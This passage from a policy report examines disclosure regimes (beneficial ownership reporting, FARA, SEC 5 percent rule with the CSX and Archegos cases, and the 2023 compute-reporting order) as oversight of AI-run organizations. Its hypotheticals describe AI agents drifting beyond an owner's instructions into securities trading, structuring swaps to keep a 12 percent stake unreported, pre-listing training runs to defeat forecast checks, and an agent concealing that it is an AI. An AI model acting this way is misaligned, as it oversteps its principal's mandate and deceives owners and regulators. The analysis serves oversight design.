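At the same time, FinCEN announced that it would delete what US companies and US persons had already reported. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues write in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the agency plans to delete the data only once and will not remove information that arrives after February 10, 2027. The database held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, only about 15,000 of them from foreign companies, so the deletion would leave roughly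 one report in a thousand.

Investigators had made little use of the reports by then. Six federal law enforcement agencies received access under a pilot program. Their monthly searches peaked at 836 in September 2024, fell to eight in March 2025 and were at 80 in March 2026. The monthly figures in GAO's June report add up to about 3,700 searches over 22 months. The Postal Inspection Service and IRS criminal investigators gave up their access in mid-2025, and the FBI's agreement expired in February 2026. Another 22 agencies, half of them inspectors general, were waiting for access in August 2025, but by March 2026 FinCEN had completed an agreement with only one more office, in the Treasury. State police and banks were due to get access in later phases, which FinCEN postponed.

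State law has not filled the gap. Thirty states require the names or addresses of an LLC's members or managers, but a manager need not be an owner. New York passed an ownership disclosure law for LLCs in 2023, but it copied the federal definition of a reporting company. When the federal definition narrowed, New York's did too, so the law now applies only to LLCs formed abroad.

### What banks still collect

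The Treasury falls back on the customer due diligence rule, in force since 2018. It requires banks, brokers and some other financial firms to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. This resembles third-party reporting, except that the firm keeps the information until an investigator asks for it. GAO points out that the rule does not capture who owned a company when it was formed, and that some transactions never pass through a covered institution.

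The rule used to require banks to ask about a customer's beneficial owners again for each new account. In February 2026 FinCEN allowed banks to ask only when a customer opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. On November 17, 2026, it proposed to make this change permanent. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number, according to the same paper. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

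WilmerHale sees little value in repeatedly collecting the same information from the same customer. That seems right for an ordinary company. But in an AI-run organization, each new account also gave an outsider a chance to question the owner, though an agent would often have answered for her. The remaining triggers are poorly suited to catching drift. When the apartment company starts sending money to a broker, its bank has no reason to doubt who owns the company. The broker, as a new institution, must still identify the owner when the account opens, but this rule does not require it to find out whether she wanted the account.

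### Burden, privacy and the Constitution

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends the rollback by arguing that reporting burdened "millions of law-abiding business owners" and that ending it does not compromise national security (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)). FinCEN adds that banks' checks already reduce the risk. The burden was real, since more than 32 million companies had to file so that investigators could find a much smaller number of criminals.

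The claim that the reports were not very useful is the weaker part of the case. GAO found no analysis in the interim rule to support it. In 2024 the Treasury itself had called the lack of timely ownership information the most significant gap in its defenses against money laundering. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), most of the inspectors general that GAO surveyed thought the data would help them detect fraud, although they were unclear about how to get access. The low number of searches does not prove that the reports were of little use, because so few agencies could search them and the reporting deadlines kept changing.

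The burden may be lighter for an AI-run organization, whose agents could complete the form in seconds. But the owner learns little from a form that no human reads. If a rule required her to answer in person, she would spend about an hour on it and would probably learn more about her company than FinCEN learned from the old report.

Privacy is a serious objection to any database of owners' birth dates and addresses. The EU's top court ruled against general public access to ownership registers in 2022, but the American database has never been open to the public. FinCEN reviews a sample of searches every month, and its officials told GAO that they had found no misuse as of March 2026. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress could pass the Act under its power to regulate commerce and that the Act does not on its face violate the Fourth Amendment, which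 protects against unreasonable searches. Both holdings still allow challenges to particular applications of the Act.

More than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Act is constitutional, arguing that it "takes a major swipe at the States' traditional authority" over companies (Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026)). The National Small Business Association wanted the Act struck down even after the rollback, so that no later administration could revive it for US companies (Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). The Court declined to hear the challenges on the first day of its term in October 2026 (MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*). The denial leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it.

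Twenty other states and Washington, D.C., sued in Oregon on October 27, 2026, to restore the federal register by overturning both the interim and the final rule. Congress let the Treasury exempt a class of companies only if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. The states argue that FinCEN exceeded this power by exempting nearly everyone the Act was meant to cover. *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement of the suit, puts the exempted share at 99.9 percent and states that the change makes it harder for state investigators to trace money.

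The states also asked the court to halt the deletion while the case proceeds, arguing that it would break federal record-keeping rules. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun the deletion. If the states win after FinCEN has deleted the earlier reports, US companies may have to report again.

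## The Foreign Agents Registration Act and its enforcement record

Since 1938, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has required people who do political work in the United States at the direction of a foreign government, party, company or individual to tell the Justice Department whom they act for. The public can read these filings. A regulator would want the same information about an AI-run organization, because an ownership report names the people who own or control a company but not whoever asked it to do a particular piece of work.

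Congress passed the Act after a special committee found that Nazi Germany had built an underground propaganda network using American firms and citizens. According to FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, Congress hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter such propaganda. The Act does not limit what agents may say or whom they may lobby.

### Who must register and what they file

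Under FARA, an "agent" is a person or organization, not software. Since Congress amended the Act in 1966, the government has had to show that the agent acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction and control. The agent must also do work the Act covers, such as lobbying or public relations meant to influence US policy. Ownership alone does not determine whether an organization must register. For example, a Washington consultancy with only American owners must register if a foreign ministry directs its lobbying.

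The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division’s Enforcement and Administration* (2016) sets out what a registrant owes:

- within ten days of the agreement, a registration that describes the agent, the principal and the work, with a copy of the agreement
- every six months, a statement of activities and of the money involved
- within 48 hours, a copy of any informational material sent to two or more people, with a label naming the foreign principal's role
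- records of the work, open to inspection until three years after it ends

The Act's broad exemptions cover diplomats, lawyers who represent foreign clients in court, some relief fundraising, and work that is purely commercial or solely religious, academic, scientific or artistic. Since 1995, lobbyists for foreign commercial interests have also been exempt if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires less detail.

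A willful violation of FARA carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). For other violations, the Justice Department can only ask a court to order compliance. A separate criminal law, section 951, requires agents of foreign governments to notify the attorney general before they act. Officials call it "espionage lite", and press reports often confuse it with FARA.

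### Seven criminal cases in fifty years

The Justice Department enforced the Act vigorously at first. FARA.us counts 19 criminal cases against 61 people and organizations in the Second World War era. But an audit by the department's inspector general found that it brought only seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas to FARA charges, two in guilty pleas to other charges and two in dismissals. At the time of the audit, the department had not sought a court order under the Act since 1991.

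Active registrations fell from a peak of 916 in 1987 to 360 at the end of 2014. Staff at the FARA Unit, the office that runs the register, blamed the filing fees introduced in 1993 and the lobbying exemption of 1995, though nobody had analyzed the decline. The auditors examined the files of 78 registrants and found that many had filed late.

| What was due | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| First registration, within ten days | 8 of 13 late, by 7 to 343 days |
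| Six-monthly statements | 39 of 78 registrants late at least once, including 8 who had filed none since January 2013 |
| New contracts, within ten days | 49 of 86 late, by 57 days on average |
| Informational materials, within 48 hours | 278 of the 457 dated items late |
| Label on informational materials | Missing from 234 of 498 items |

The auditors chose these files partly for risk, so the register as a whole may have been in better order. But the sample included only agents who had registered, so the figures cannot show how many never did.

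### Prosecutions after the audit

In 2018 alone, four people pleaded guilty to charges involving FARA, including Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman. By March 2026 the department had brought several dozen criminal FARA charges since the audit, according to Covington's *FARA* (2026), a guide for lawyers. One case can include several charges, so this number is not directly comparable with the earlier seven. The department also began publishing its advisory opinions, which it writes for people who ask whether they must register.

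Some of the new cases succeeded, usually where there was also evidence of another crime. Imaad Zuberi, a fundraiser who lobbied for Sri Lanka, was sentenced to 12 years in prison for FARA and other offenses. Many other cases failed, as FARA.us, Saul Ewing and ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026) record.

| Defendant and year charged or resolved | Alleged principal | Outcome |
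|---|---|---|
| Bijan Rafiekian, 2019 | Turkey | A jury convicted him, a judge overturned the verdict, an appeals court disagreed, and the department dropped the case in 2023 |
| Elliott Broidy, 2020 | Malaysian financier Jho Low | Pleaded guilty; Trump pardoned him |
| Kaveh Afrasiabi, 2021 | Iran | Joe Biden pardoned him in a prisoner swap |
| Henry Cuellar, 2024 | Azerbaijan | The department dropped the foreign-agent charges; Trump pardoned him on the rest |
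| Linda Sun, 2024 | China | The jury could not agree in December 2025; jury selection for a second trial is due in January 2027 |
| Sue Mi Terry, 2024 | South Korea | In October 2026 the department agreed to drop the case after a year if she stays out of trouble |

Politics explains several of these outcomes, but Rafiekian's case depended on whether prosecutors could prove that Turkey directed his firm's work. When the firm eventually registered, it named a Dutch company as its only foreign principal and indicated that no government supervised that company. Prosecutors said Turkish officials had approved the budget and received regular updates through an intermediary.

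A registered agent can also hide work by doing it through a second firm. Barry Bennett's consultancy had registered its work for Qatar, but he and Douglas Watts then set up an unregistered company, Yemen Watch, to run a $773,000 campaign against Saudi Arabia. Both men avoided trial by agreeing to pay fines, and Bennett agreed to correct the consultancy's filings.

### The Wynn case

In May 2018 the Justice Department advised the casino developer Steve Wynn to register for work it believed he had done for the Chinese government. Wynn refused, and the two sides exchanged letters for four years (D.C. Circuit 2024). The department sued in 2022 to make him register, but lost because any relationship he had with China was over by then.

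The appeals court upheld that result in June 2024, holding that the duty to register ends when the agent's relationship with the principal ends. It relied on its own 1987 decision in a criminal case, *McGoff*, which held that the five-year limit on prosecution runs from an agent's last act for the principal. The court reasoned that if the duty to register continued forever, that period would never begin. It declined to rehear the case in December 2024.

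King & Spalding's *Attorney General of the United States v. Wynn* (2024) points out that prosecution is now the only remedy for past violations in that circuit. Prosecution is a poor substitute for disclosure because prosecutors have to prove willfulness, so an agent who honestly misread the law can finish the work without ever disclosing it. The Foreign Agents Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general order registration after the fact.

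### Policy from February 2025 to late 2026

On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force and told the FARA Unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance. Congress wrote FARA to expose operations that spread information in the United States rather than extract it. King & Spalding's *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) noted that Bondi's policy, read literally, might exclude those operations.

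Saul Ewing found no significant new FARA prosecution in 2025. Prosecutors cited the memorandum when they dropped the charges against Cuellar, a sitting congressman, but they continued at least one older case. In May 2026 a jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of failing to register while he lobbied under a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company.

By contrast, in a September 2025 memorandum, the president directed the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate nongovernmental organizations and Americans with close foreign ties for violating FARA by supporting groups that encourage domestic terrorism. As of May 2026, the law firm Saul Ewing knew of no resulting prosecution.

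The department's guidance was also erratic. It published 17 advisory opinions in October and November 2025 and quickly withdrew them, though FARA.us reported 12 new ones in the fall of 2026. In August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche became attorney general, the department announced that it still planned to finish a revision of the FARA rules begun in 2021. Its January 2025 draft would have narrowed the commercial exemption, but the final rule should widen exemptions that companies and law firms use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The final rule has no publication date.

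The department then warned the public on September 16 that unregistered agents face civil and criminal penalties. The law firm Wiley thought this might signal more enforcement (*DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, 2026). The next prominent case fit Bondi's policy. In November a grand jury indicted a Russian national, Igor D'iu, over an alleged scheme to surveil and gather information on a Silicon Valley technology and defense company (U.S. Department of Justice, *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026).

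Six states have passed laws that resemble FARA. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) reported that Nebraska's law, which took effect in October 2025, drew no registrations in its first six months. The register cannot show whether Nebraska has no foreign agents or has some who did not register.

### Why the Act is weak

Vague definitions make it hard to prove that anyone had to register. Unit staff told the inspector general that they rarely find specific evidence of foreign direction and control. An organization can take a foreign government's money, publish opinions that government likes and truthfully say it received no order. The Act also doesn't define "informational materials".

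The exemptions cause a different problem by letting agents choose a less demanding register, the one under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Lobbyists below certain levels of income or spending don't have to register under that Act, and the congressional staff who run the system don't inspect anyone. Unit staff worried that foreign governments could use commercial clients as cover.

The department can inspect the books of people who have registered, but at the time of the audit it could not compel documents from people who had not, including any who were deliberately avoiding registration. It asked Congress for that power in 1991 and 1999, without success.

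The unit also had just eight people, at most three of them lawyers. It conducted 87 inspections from 2008 to 2014, up from eight in the previous eight years, but in 11 cases the missing documents had still not appeared by January 2016.

The FARA unit relied on voluntary compliance. Over ten years it sent about 130 letters to possible agents, and 38 recipients registered. Staff opposed fines for late filing because they feared fines would discourage disclosure, and they normally would not go to court unless someone directly refused to comply. According to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*, AJ+, an Al Jazeera affiliate, received a formal determination that it had to register, but it did not register and was not sued.

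Prosecutions increased after 2016 without a major change to the statute, which suggests that reluctance to enforce it largely explained why there had been so few before. Without a major statutory change to undo, an attorney general could reverse the increase with a memorandum. Yet registrations rose slightly in 2025. Saul Ewing advises clients to keep complying because a later administration could still prosecute within five years, and some agents may be filing for that reason.

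### Too broad or too weak?

Critics who think the Act chills speech can point to its targets. In 1951 the Justice Department indicted the Peace Information Center, an antinuclear group chaired by W.E.B. Du Bois, and five of its officers. In December 2025, 26 Republican state attorneys general asked the department to investigate two climate nonprofits. *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026), an article in the socialist newspaper The Militant, condemns an August 2026 ruling against four activists as a blow to constitutional rights. A jury had acquitted them of acting as Russian agents but convicted them of conspiring to do so. The case apparently arose under section 951 rather than FARA, but that distinction may not reassure activists who take foreign grants.

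Others think the Act is too weak. Responsible Statecraft's *Lobbyists win* argues that Bondi's memorandum all but removed the fear of getting caught. ACDC's *The Leniency Lobby* (2026) calls on Congress to close gaps that let foreigners facing accountability at home hide attempts to buy impunity in Washington. It also shows that the register is useful when people file, because ACDC's researchers could count 13 new lobbying relationships with high-risk foreigners in 2025, up from six in 2024.

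Both complaints can be right. A broad law that binds few people in practice leaves officials to choose whom to pursue, and they may choose a critic over a well-connected lobbyist. More power to demand documents would help the department find hidden agents, but it would also make selective enforcement more dangerous. The inspector general supported the power only with "rigorous controls and oversight".

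### Direction in an AI-run organization

FARA would apply to an AI-run public relations firm much as it does to any other. If a foreign ministry hired the firm, the firm would have to file the contract and report its payments. But its human owner might not know who the client was, in which case she would not have willfully broken the law. The firm's AI agents might also finish a campaign within days, whereas the department spent four years writing to Wynn. Under the ruling in his case, the department could not make the firm register once the work was over.

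FBI agents and prosecutors told the inspector general that the wish to avoid registration often comes from the foreign principal's agent, who wants to keep the credibility of an independent voice. The FARA Unit disagreed that principals were indifferent to whether their agents registered. Luna had a similar motive for not saying it was an AI.

The Act is less suited to drift, because it assumes a principal who gives instructions. The apartment company has no hidden client. If it had to register whose direction it followed, it would name its owner and attach her original instructions. The filing would be accurate, but it would not mention securities trading, which she never ordered.

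The six-monthly statement would be more useful. For the apartment company, it would disclose the payments to a broker within about half a year, along with a copy of instructions about filling buildings.

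## Derivatives and the five percent ownership rule

Payments to a broker show that an organization trades, but not what it has bought. Under US securities law, anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must report it publicly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The duty depends on who can vote or sell the shares. Derivatives can give an investor the same gains and losses as a large shareholder without either power, and two well-known cases show how large a position such an investor can build before anyone has to file.

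### What a large shareholder must file

Congress created the rule in the Williams Act of 1968 so that ordinary shareholders would learn when someone was building a stake that might change who controlled their company. Under the rule, a "beneficial owner" is any person, company or fund with the power to vote a share or decide on its sale, so it need not be the human at the end of an ownership chain. Investors who act together count as one owner, so three allies who hold 4 percent each must still file.

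An investor files Schedule 13D if it wants to influence control of the company. Passive investors and many institutions can file the shorter Schedule 13G instead, as DFIN's *SEC Adopts Amendments Rules Governing Beneficial Ownership Reporting* explains. On Schedule 13D, the investor discloses its identity, the source of its money, why it bought the shares and whether it plans to sell, merge or restructure the company.

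For decades, investors had to file Schedule 13D within ten days of crossing 5 percent ownership. The deadline is now five business days, according to Bracewell's *SEC Modernizes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, and filers may have as little as two business days to report a material change (Alston & Bird, 2023). Passive investors also have five business days to file Schedule 13G, while most institutions have until 45 days after the end of the quarter.

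This is one of the better existing rules for noticing drift because it requires buyers to state their purpose. If the apartment company's agents bought 6 percent of a listed builder, the company would have about a week to explain publicly why a landlord wanted the stake. An owner who didn't know about the purchase might then learn of it from news coverage.

### How a swap separates the gains from the shares

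In a total return swap, a bank pays an investor whatever a block of shares would have earned. The investor pays the bank interest, as if it had borrowed the money to buy the shares, and covers any fall in their price. Neither side has to own the shares. But a bank that owned none would lose money whenever the price rose, so it usually buys the same number to protect itself, as the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011).

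In an invented example, the listed builder has 10 million shares priced at $10 each, and the apartment company's agents want to profit from 12 percent of those shares.

1. The company buys 300,000 shares, or 3 percent, for $3 million.
2. It signs swaps with three banks, each covering another 300,000 shares. Together they cover 9 percent of the builder, worth $9 million.
3. Each bank buys 300,000 shares and takes a deposit, called margin, from the company. At 10 percent, the deposits total $900,000.
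4. The company pays interest on the $9 million. At 5 percent, that costs $450,000 a year. The banks pay it the equivalent of any dividends.
5. If the share price rises to $12, the banks owe the company $1.8 million. Its own shares gain $600,000, which brings the total to $2.4 million, exactly what a 12 percent shareholder would have made before interest.
6. If the price falls to $9 instead, the company owes the banks $900,000 and loses $300,000 on its own shares.

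The company has put down $3.9 million to bet on $12 million of shares.

| Holder | Shares it can vote | Share of the builder's gains and losses | Over 5 percent for filing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment company | 3 percent | 12 percent | No |
| Each of the three banks | 3 percent | None, because the swap cancels them out | No |

When a cash-settled swap ends, the bank pays or collects the last price difference and normally sells its shares. The two sides can also agree that the bank will hand the shares over. The company would then own 12 percent outright, and its five business days to file a disclosure would start.

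### TCI and the CSX railroad

The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a hedge fund run by Christopher Hohn, used swaps this way against CSX, one of the largest US railroads. TCI thought that new policies, and if necessary new managers, would raise the share price. It bought its first swaps in October 2006. According to Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*, TCI's exposure reached 8.8 percent of CSX by the end of the year and 13.6 percent by mid-February 2007, all through swaps. By April, when TCI had also begun to buy shares, its exposure was 15.1 percent.

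TCI divided the swaps among eight banks so that no single bank would have to buy more than 5 percent of CSX and file a report. In the autumn, as a fight over board seats became likely, it moved almost all of them to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. Hohn admitted he thought those two banks might be helpful if they voted their shares. TCI left swaps on 1,000 shares with each of the other six banks to obscure which banks mattered. In December 2007 it filed a Schedule 13D with a second hedge fund, 3G Capital, and the two funds later proposed candidates for five of the twelve seats on CSX's board.

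CSX sued, and Kaplan ruled in June 2008. He saw "persuasive arguments" that TCI was the beneficial owner of the banks' shares under the ordinary definition, but he did not decide the point. He relied on an anti-evasion rule, which covers anyone who uses a contract to avoid becoming a beneficial owner as part of a "plan or scheme to evade" the duty to report. SEC staff had taken a narrower view in a letter to him a week earlier, that such a swap was lawful unless it was a sham or created a false appearance, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Federal District Court Rejects SEC Staff Position* (2008).

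Kaplan also found that TCI and 3G had acted as a group since February 2007, ten months before they filed. He ordered them not to break the rule again, but under precedent he could not stop them from voting their shares. Two weeks later they won seats on the board (McDermott's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* (2011)).

The appeals court did not explain its view until July 2011, and it left the main question about swaps open because its three judges disagreed. It considered only the shares the funds owned outright, which together had passed 5 percent by April 10, 2007. It canceled Kaplan's order and asked him to determine whether the funds had formed a group to acquire shares. It agreed that the funds could vote, because shareholders had been able to read the Schedule 13D for six months before the meeting. A fund that files late can therefore keep its votes if it files well before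 the election, although the SEC can still seek penalties.

One of the three, Judge Winter, wrote separately that a swap gives an investor no control unless the bank has agreed to sell the investor the shares or vote them as the investor wishes. He pointed out that when TCI wanted votes, it had to end swaps and buy shares at the market price. This describes the investor's legal rights fairly but leaves out a practical advantage that Kaplan had noticed. Banks sell their shares when a swap ends, so TCI could choose when a large supply would reach the market, and few other buyers would know it was coming.

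### Archegos and its banks

TCI wanted influence over a company, which is what Congress had in mind in 1968. Archegos Capital Management, which invested Bill Hwang's personal fortune, instead used swaps to bet enormous sums on share prices. On March 25, 2021, it told its banks that it had $120 billion in gross exposure, which adds together bets on rising and falling prices, and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. It defaulted the next day. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, and Nomura and Morgan Stanley were also hit, according to Caixin's *Incompetence Caused Archegos Bust That Wiped Billions From Chinese Edtech Firms* (2021).

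No public filing had revealed the size of these bets, because the swaps gave Archegos neither votes nor the right to sell the banks' shares. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of the bank's directors commissioned from a law firm, explains how the position grew. In 2019 the bank cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent, so a $100 million bet needed a deposit of $7.5 million instead of $20 million. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a shrinking part of the bank's potential loss as the shares rose.

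Archegos had at least six banks besides Credit Suisse, which saw only what an employee called "a vertical slice" of its portfolio. Credit Suisse did not know the total size of Archegos's positions, though it knew which companies Archegos was betting on because Archegos had told it that the other banks held a similar mix. In February 2021, one of Credit Suisse's credit analysts worried that if several banks demanded more margin at once, Archegos might have to sell everything. Roughly that happened the next month, when shares in ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, began to fall on March 22 and the banks' demands used up its cash by March 25.

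Better disclosure might not have prevented Credit Suisse's losses on Archegos. The committee thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank, but concluded that the bank already had ample information to act on. In August 2020 the bank estimated that it could lose nearly $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of $20 million. When risk staff proposed asking for another $1 billion in margin, the head of the unit that dealt with Archegos replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank had earned about $16 million from that business in 2020. In the two weeks before the default, Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion of excess margin to Archegos.

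A public report would have been more useful to people who had no access to the bank's files. Shareholders in ViacomCBS could not tell how much of the demand for their shares came from one heavily indebted investor. A rival bank could have compared the total in the report with the capital Archegos had reported to it, and refused to lend more.

### What regulators changed and what they dropped

Wachtell Lipton's *Decision in CSX on Derivatives and Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2008) argued that the CSX case showed why the rules should cover derivatives, contracts such as swaps whose value depends on another asset. The SEC revised the rules in October 2023. It shortened the filing deadlines, clarified that a Schedule 13D must cover derivatives based on the company's shares, and required machine-readable filings starting in December 2024 (JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize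 Beneficial Ownership Reporting*).

But only investors who already have to file must describe their derivatives. The SEC proposed a rule on when holding cash-settled derivatives would itself count as beneficial ownership, but it issued guidance instead of adopting the rule, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Accelerates Schedule 13D/G Filing Deadlines and Issues Guidance* (2023). Under this guidance, such derivatives can make an investor a beneficial owner in some circumstances. The guidance does not cover security-based swaps (Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Amends Section 13 Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*), the legal category that includes a swap on one company's shares. A 2011 SEC release covers those, and Judge Winter read it as contradicting Kaplan's analysis.

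In December 2021, nine months after Archegos collapsed, the SEC proposed a separate rule that would have done more. It would have required investors to report large positions in security-based swaps, along with related securities, and made those positions public (Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*). The rule would have counted the apartment company's swaps and shares together if the position was large enough. On June 12, 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew this and 13 other proposals (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues 2025, *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule*).

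The SEC has since moved further toward lighter reporting. In April 2026, it and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most other derivatives, proposed raising the threshold at which hedge fund advisers must file a confidential report from $150 million to $1 billion in private funds under management (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026)). LexBlog's *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published* (2026) describes the SEC's plans for the rest of the year, published in July, as also broadly deregulatory. Regulators can consult databases of swap trades, but the public still cannot look up who holds a large swap position.

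### The case for letting investors stay hidden

Activist investors buy into badly run companies and press them to improve. They pay for the whole campaign but receive only their share of the benefit, so a small stake may not be worth the trouble. If a $1 million campaign would raise the value of the $100 million builder by 15 percent, an activist with 5 percent would gain $750,000, less than the campaign cost. With 12 percent it would gain $1.8 million. Once it discloses its stake, other investors bid up the price of the remaining shares. The law firm Bartlit Beck concludes that activists need to invest secretly, in amounts large enough to repay their efforts. Early disclosure also warns the managers, who can begin to defend themselves.

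This is a good argument against a very low threshold or a one-day deadline. It is less convincing as a defense of what TCI did. TCI told CSX about its investment within weeks and said in February 2007 that it "owned" 14 percent, so the managers were warned. The other shareholders did not know, and some of them presumably sold at prices they would have refused had they known. The argument also does not help an investor like Archegos, whose profits depended on share prices rather than on a campaign to improve a company.

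Judge Winter worried instead that a broad standard leads to years of litigation over what somebody intended, whereas investors can follow a rule that names a precise trigger. The CSX case supports his view, since the appeals court was still asking for findings more than four years after the events.

### Thresholds and legal form

Even with a threshold of 1 percent, TCI would have had nothing to report in February 2007, because it owned no shares. Its banks would have had to file, but TCI could have avoided those filings by using 14 banks instead of eight. The rule is based on the power to vote and sell shares, which encourages investors to obtain the same economic interest, and some of the same influence, through a contract that confers neither power. A rule that combined shares and swaps would have required TCI to disclose its position at 5 percent, but investors could still have avoided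 it with a new type of contract that the rule did not cover.

Neither case involved an AI manager, so we can only infer what one would do. TCI needed people to understand the filing rules and keep track of eight banks. An AI manager could probably compare hundreds of possible structures with little effort, discard those that require a filing, and search again whenever the law changed. An instruction to buy cheaply would be enough reason to do this, because disclosure tends to raise the price of the shares it still wants.

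The anti-evasion rule might not apply to such an agent. Kaplan could infer a scheme from TCI's emails and from testimony he did not believe. If the apartment company's agent compared structures and rejected those that required a filing, its logs might be even better evidence, though a court would have to decide whether software can have a plan to evade. If the agent chose swaps only because they tie up less cash, there would be no scheme, but the company would still have the same hidden 12 percent. Banks could limit which structures the agent could use by refusing the swaps or demanding more margin, though Credit Suisse had that power over Archegos and did not use it in time.

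## The 2023 US order to report large training runs, and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest training runs, the computations that produce AI models, and on the clusters of chips that perform them. The government wanted to find out who had enough computing power to build the most capable models. Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, before Commerce had finished a proposed rule to make the reports quarterly.

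### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order defined these as broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A developer cannot be sure whether a model it has not built yet will meet that definition, so the order also set thresholds measured in computing operations, which applied until the Commerce Department issued its own.

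| What passed the threshold | Threshold | What someone had to report |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Current and planned training, who holds the finished model, how the company protects both from theft, and the results of safety tests |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with fast links between machines | A peak of 10^20 operations per second | Its existence, location and total computing power |

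The order measured training runs in "integer or floating-point operations", according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation such as a multiplication. The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

Biden demanded these reports under the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law. The Act lets a president require reports, inspect a company's books and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can supply the military. Commerce explained in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could develop the strongest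 models, whether those models were reliable enough for defense work, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them.

This was a reasonable argument for a survey of the industry but a more awkward basis for a permanent safety regime, because Congress had never voted on whether AI developers should report their safety tests. The Act's penalty for willful refusal was a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine was also small compared with the cost of a large training run, although an executive might take the prison term seriously. Other parts of section 4.2, on foreign customers of cloud providers, rested on a national emergency over cyberattacks, according to Biden's message to the U.S. House of Representatives. The rule to carry them out also stalled.

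### From one survey to quarterly reports

On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The department treats the answers as confidential, so outsiders know which subjects the survey covered but not how any company answered.

The rule proposed on September 11, 2024, would have made the survey quarterly. A company above either threshold would have told Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security what it had done that quarter and what it planned for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the bureau would then have sent follow-up questions. The rule kept the order's thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but it counted only clusters with links of at least 300 gigabits per second,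 up from 100 in the order. Only "covered U.S. persons" would have had to answer, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

The information Commerce wanted included tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find flaws in software, influence events or copy itself. A company that dropped below the thresholds still had to file seven more quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed.

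The six-month forecast is the part of the rule most relevant to drift. Suppose AI agents run most of the research at a developer and start a large training run that no executive has considered. If the run was missing from the last forecast, an official who compared that forecast with the new report would have a reason to call and ask who approved it. Many of these calls would be false alarms, since AI companies often change their plans, but even those would make a human at the company check who approved the run. The forecast would be less useful if the same agents wrote it, because they could list the run in advance.

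### How many chips, and how long?

We can work out what the thresholds meant in practice from the speed of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip when Biden signed the order. It can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers often use for training.

1. A cluster that peaks at 10^20 operations per second needs 10^20 ÷ 10^15, or about 100,000 chips.
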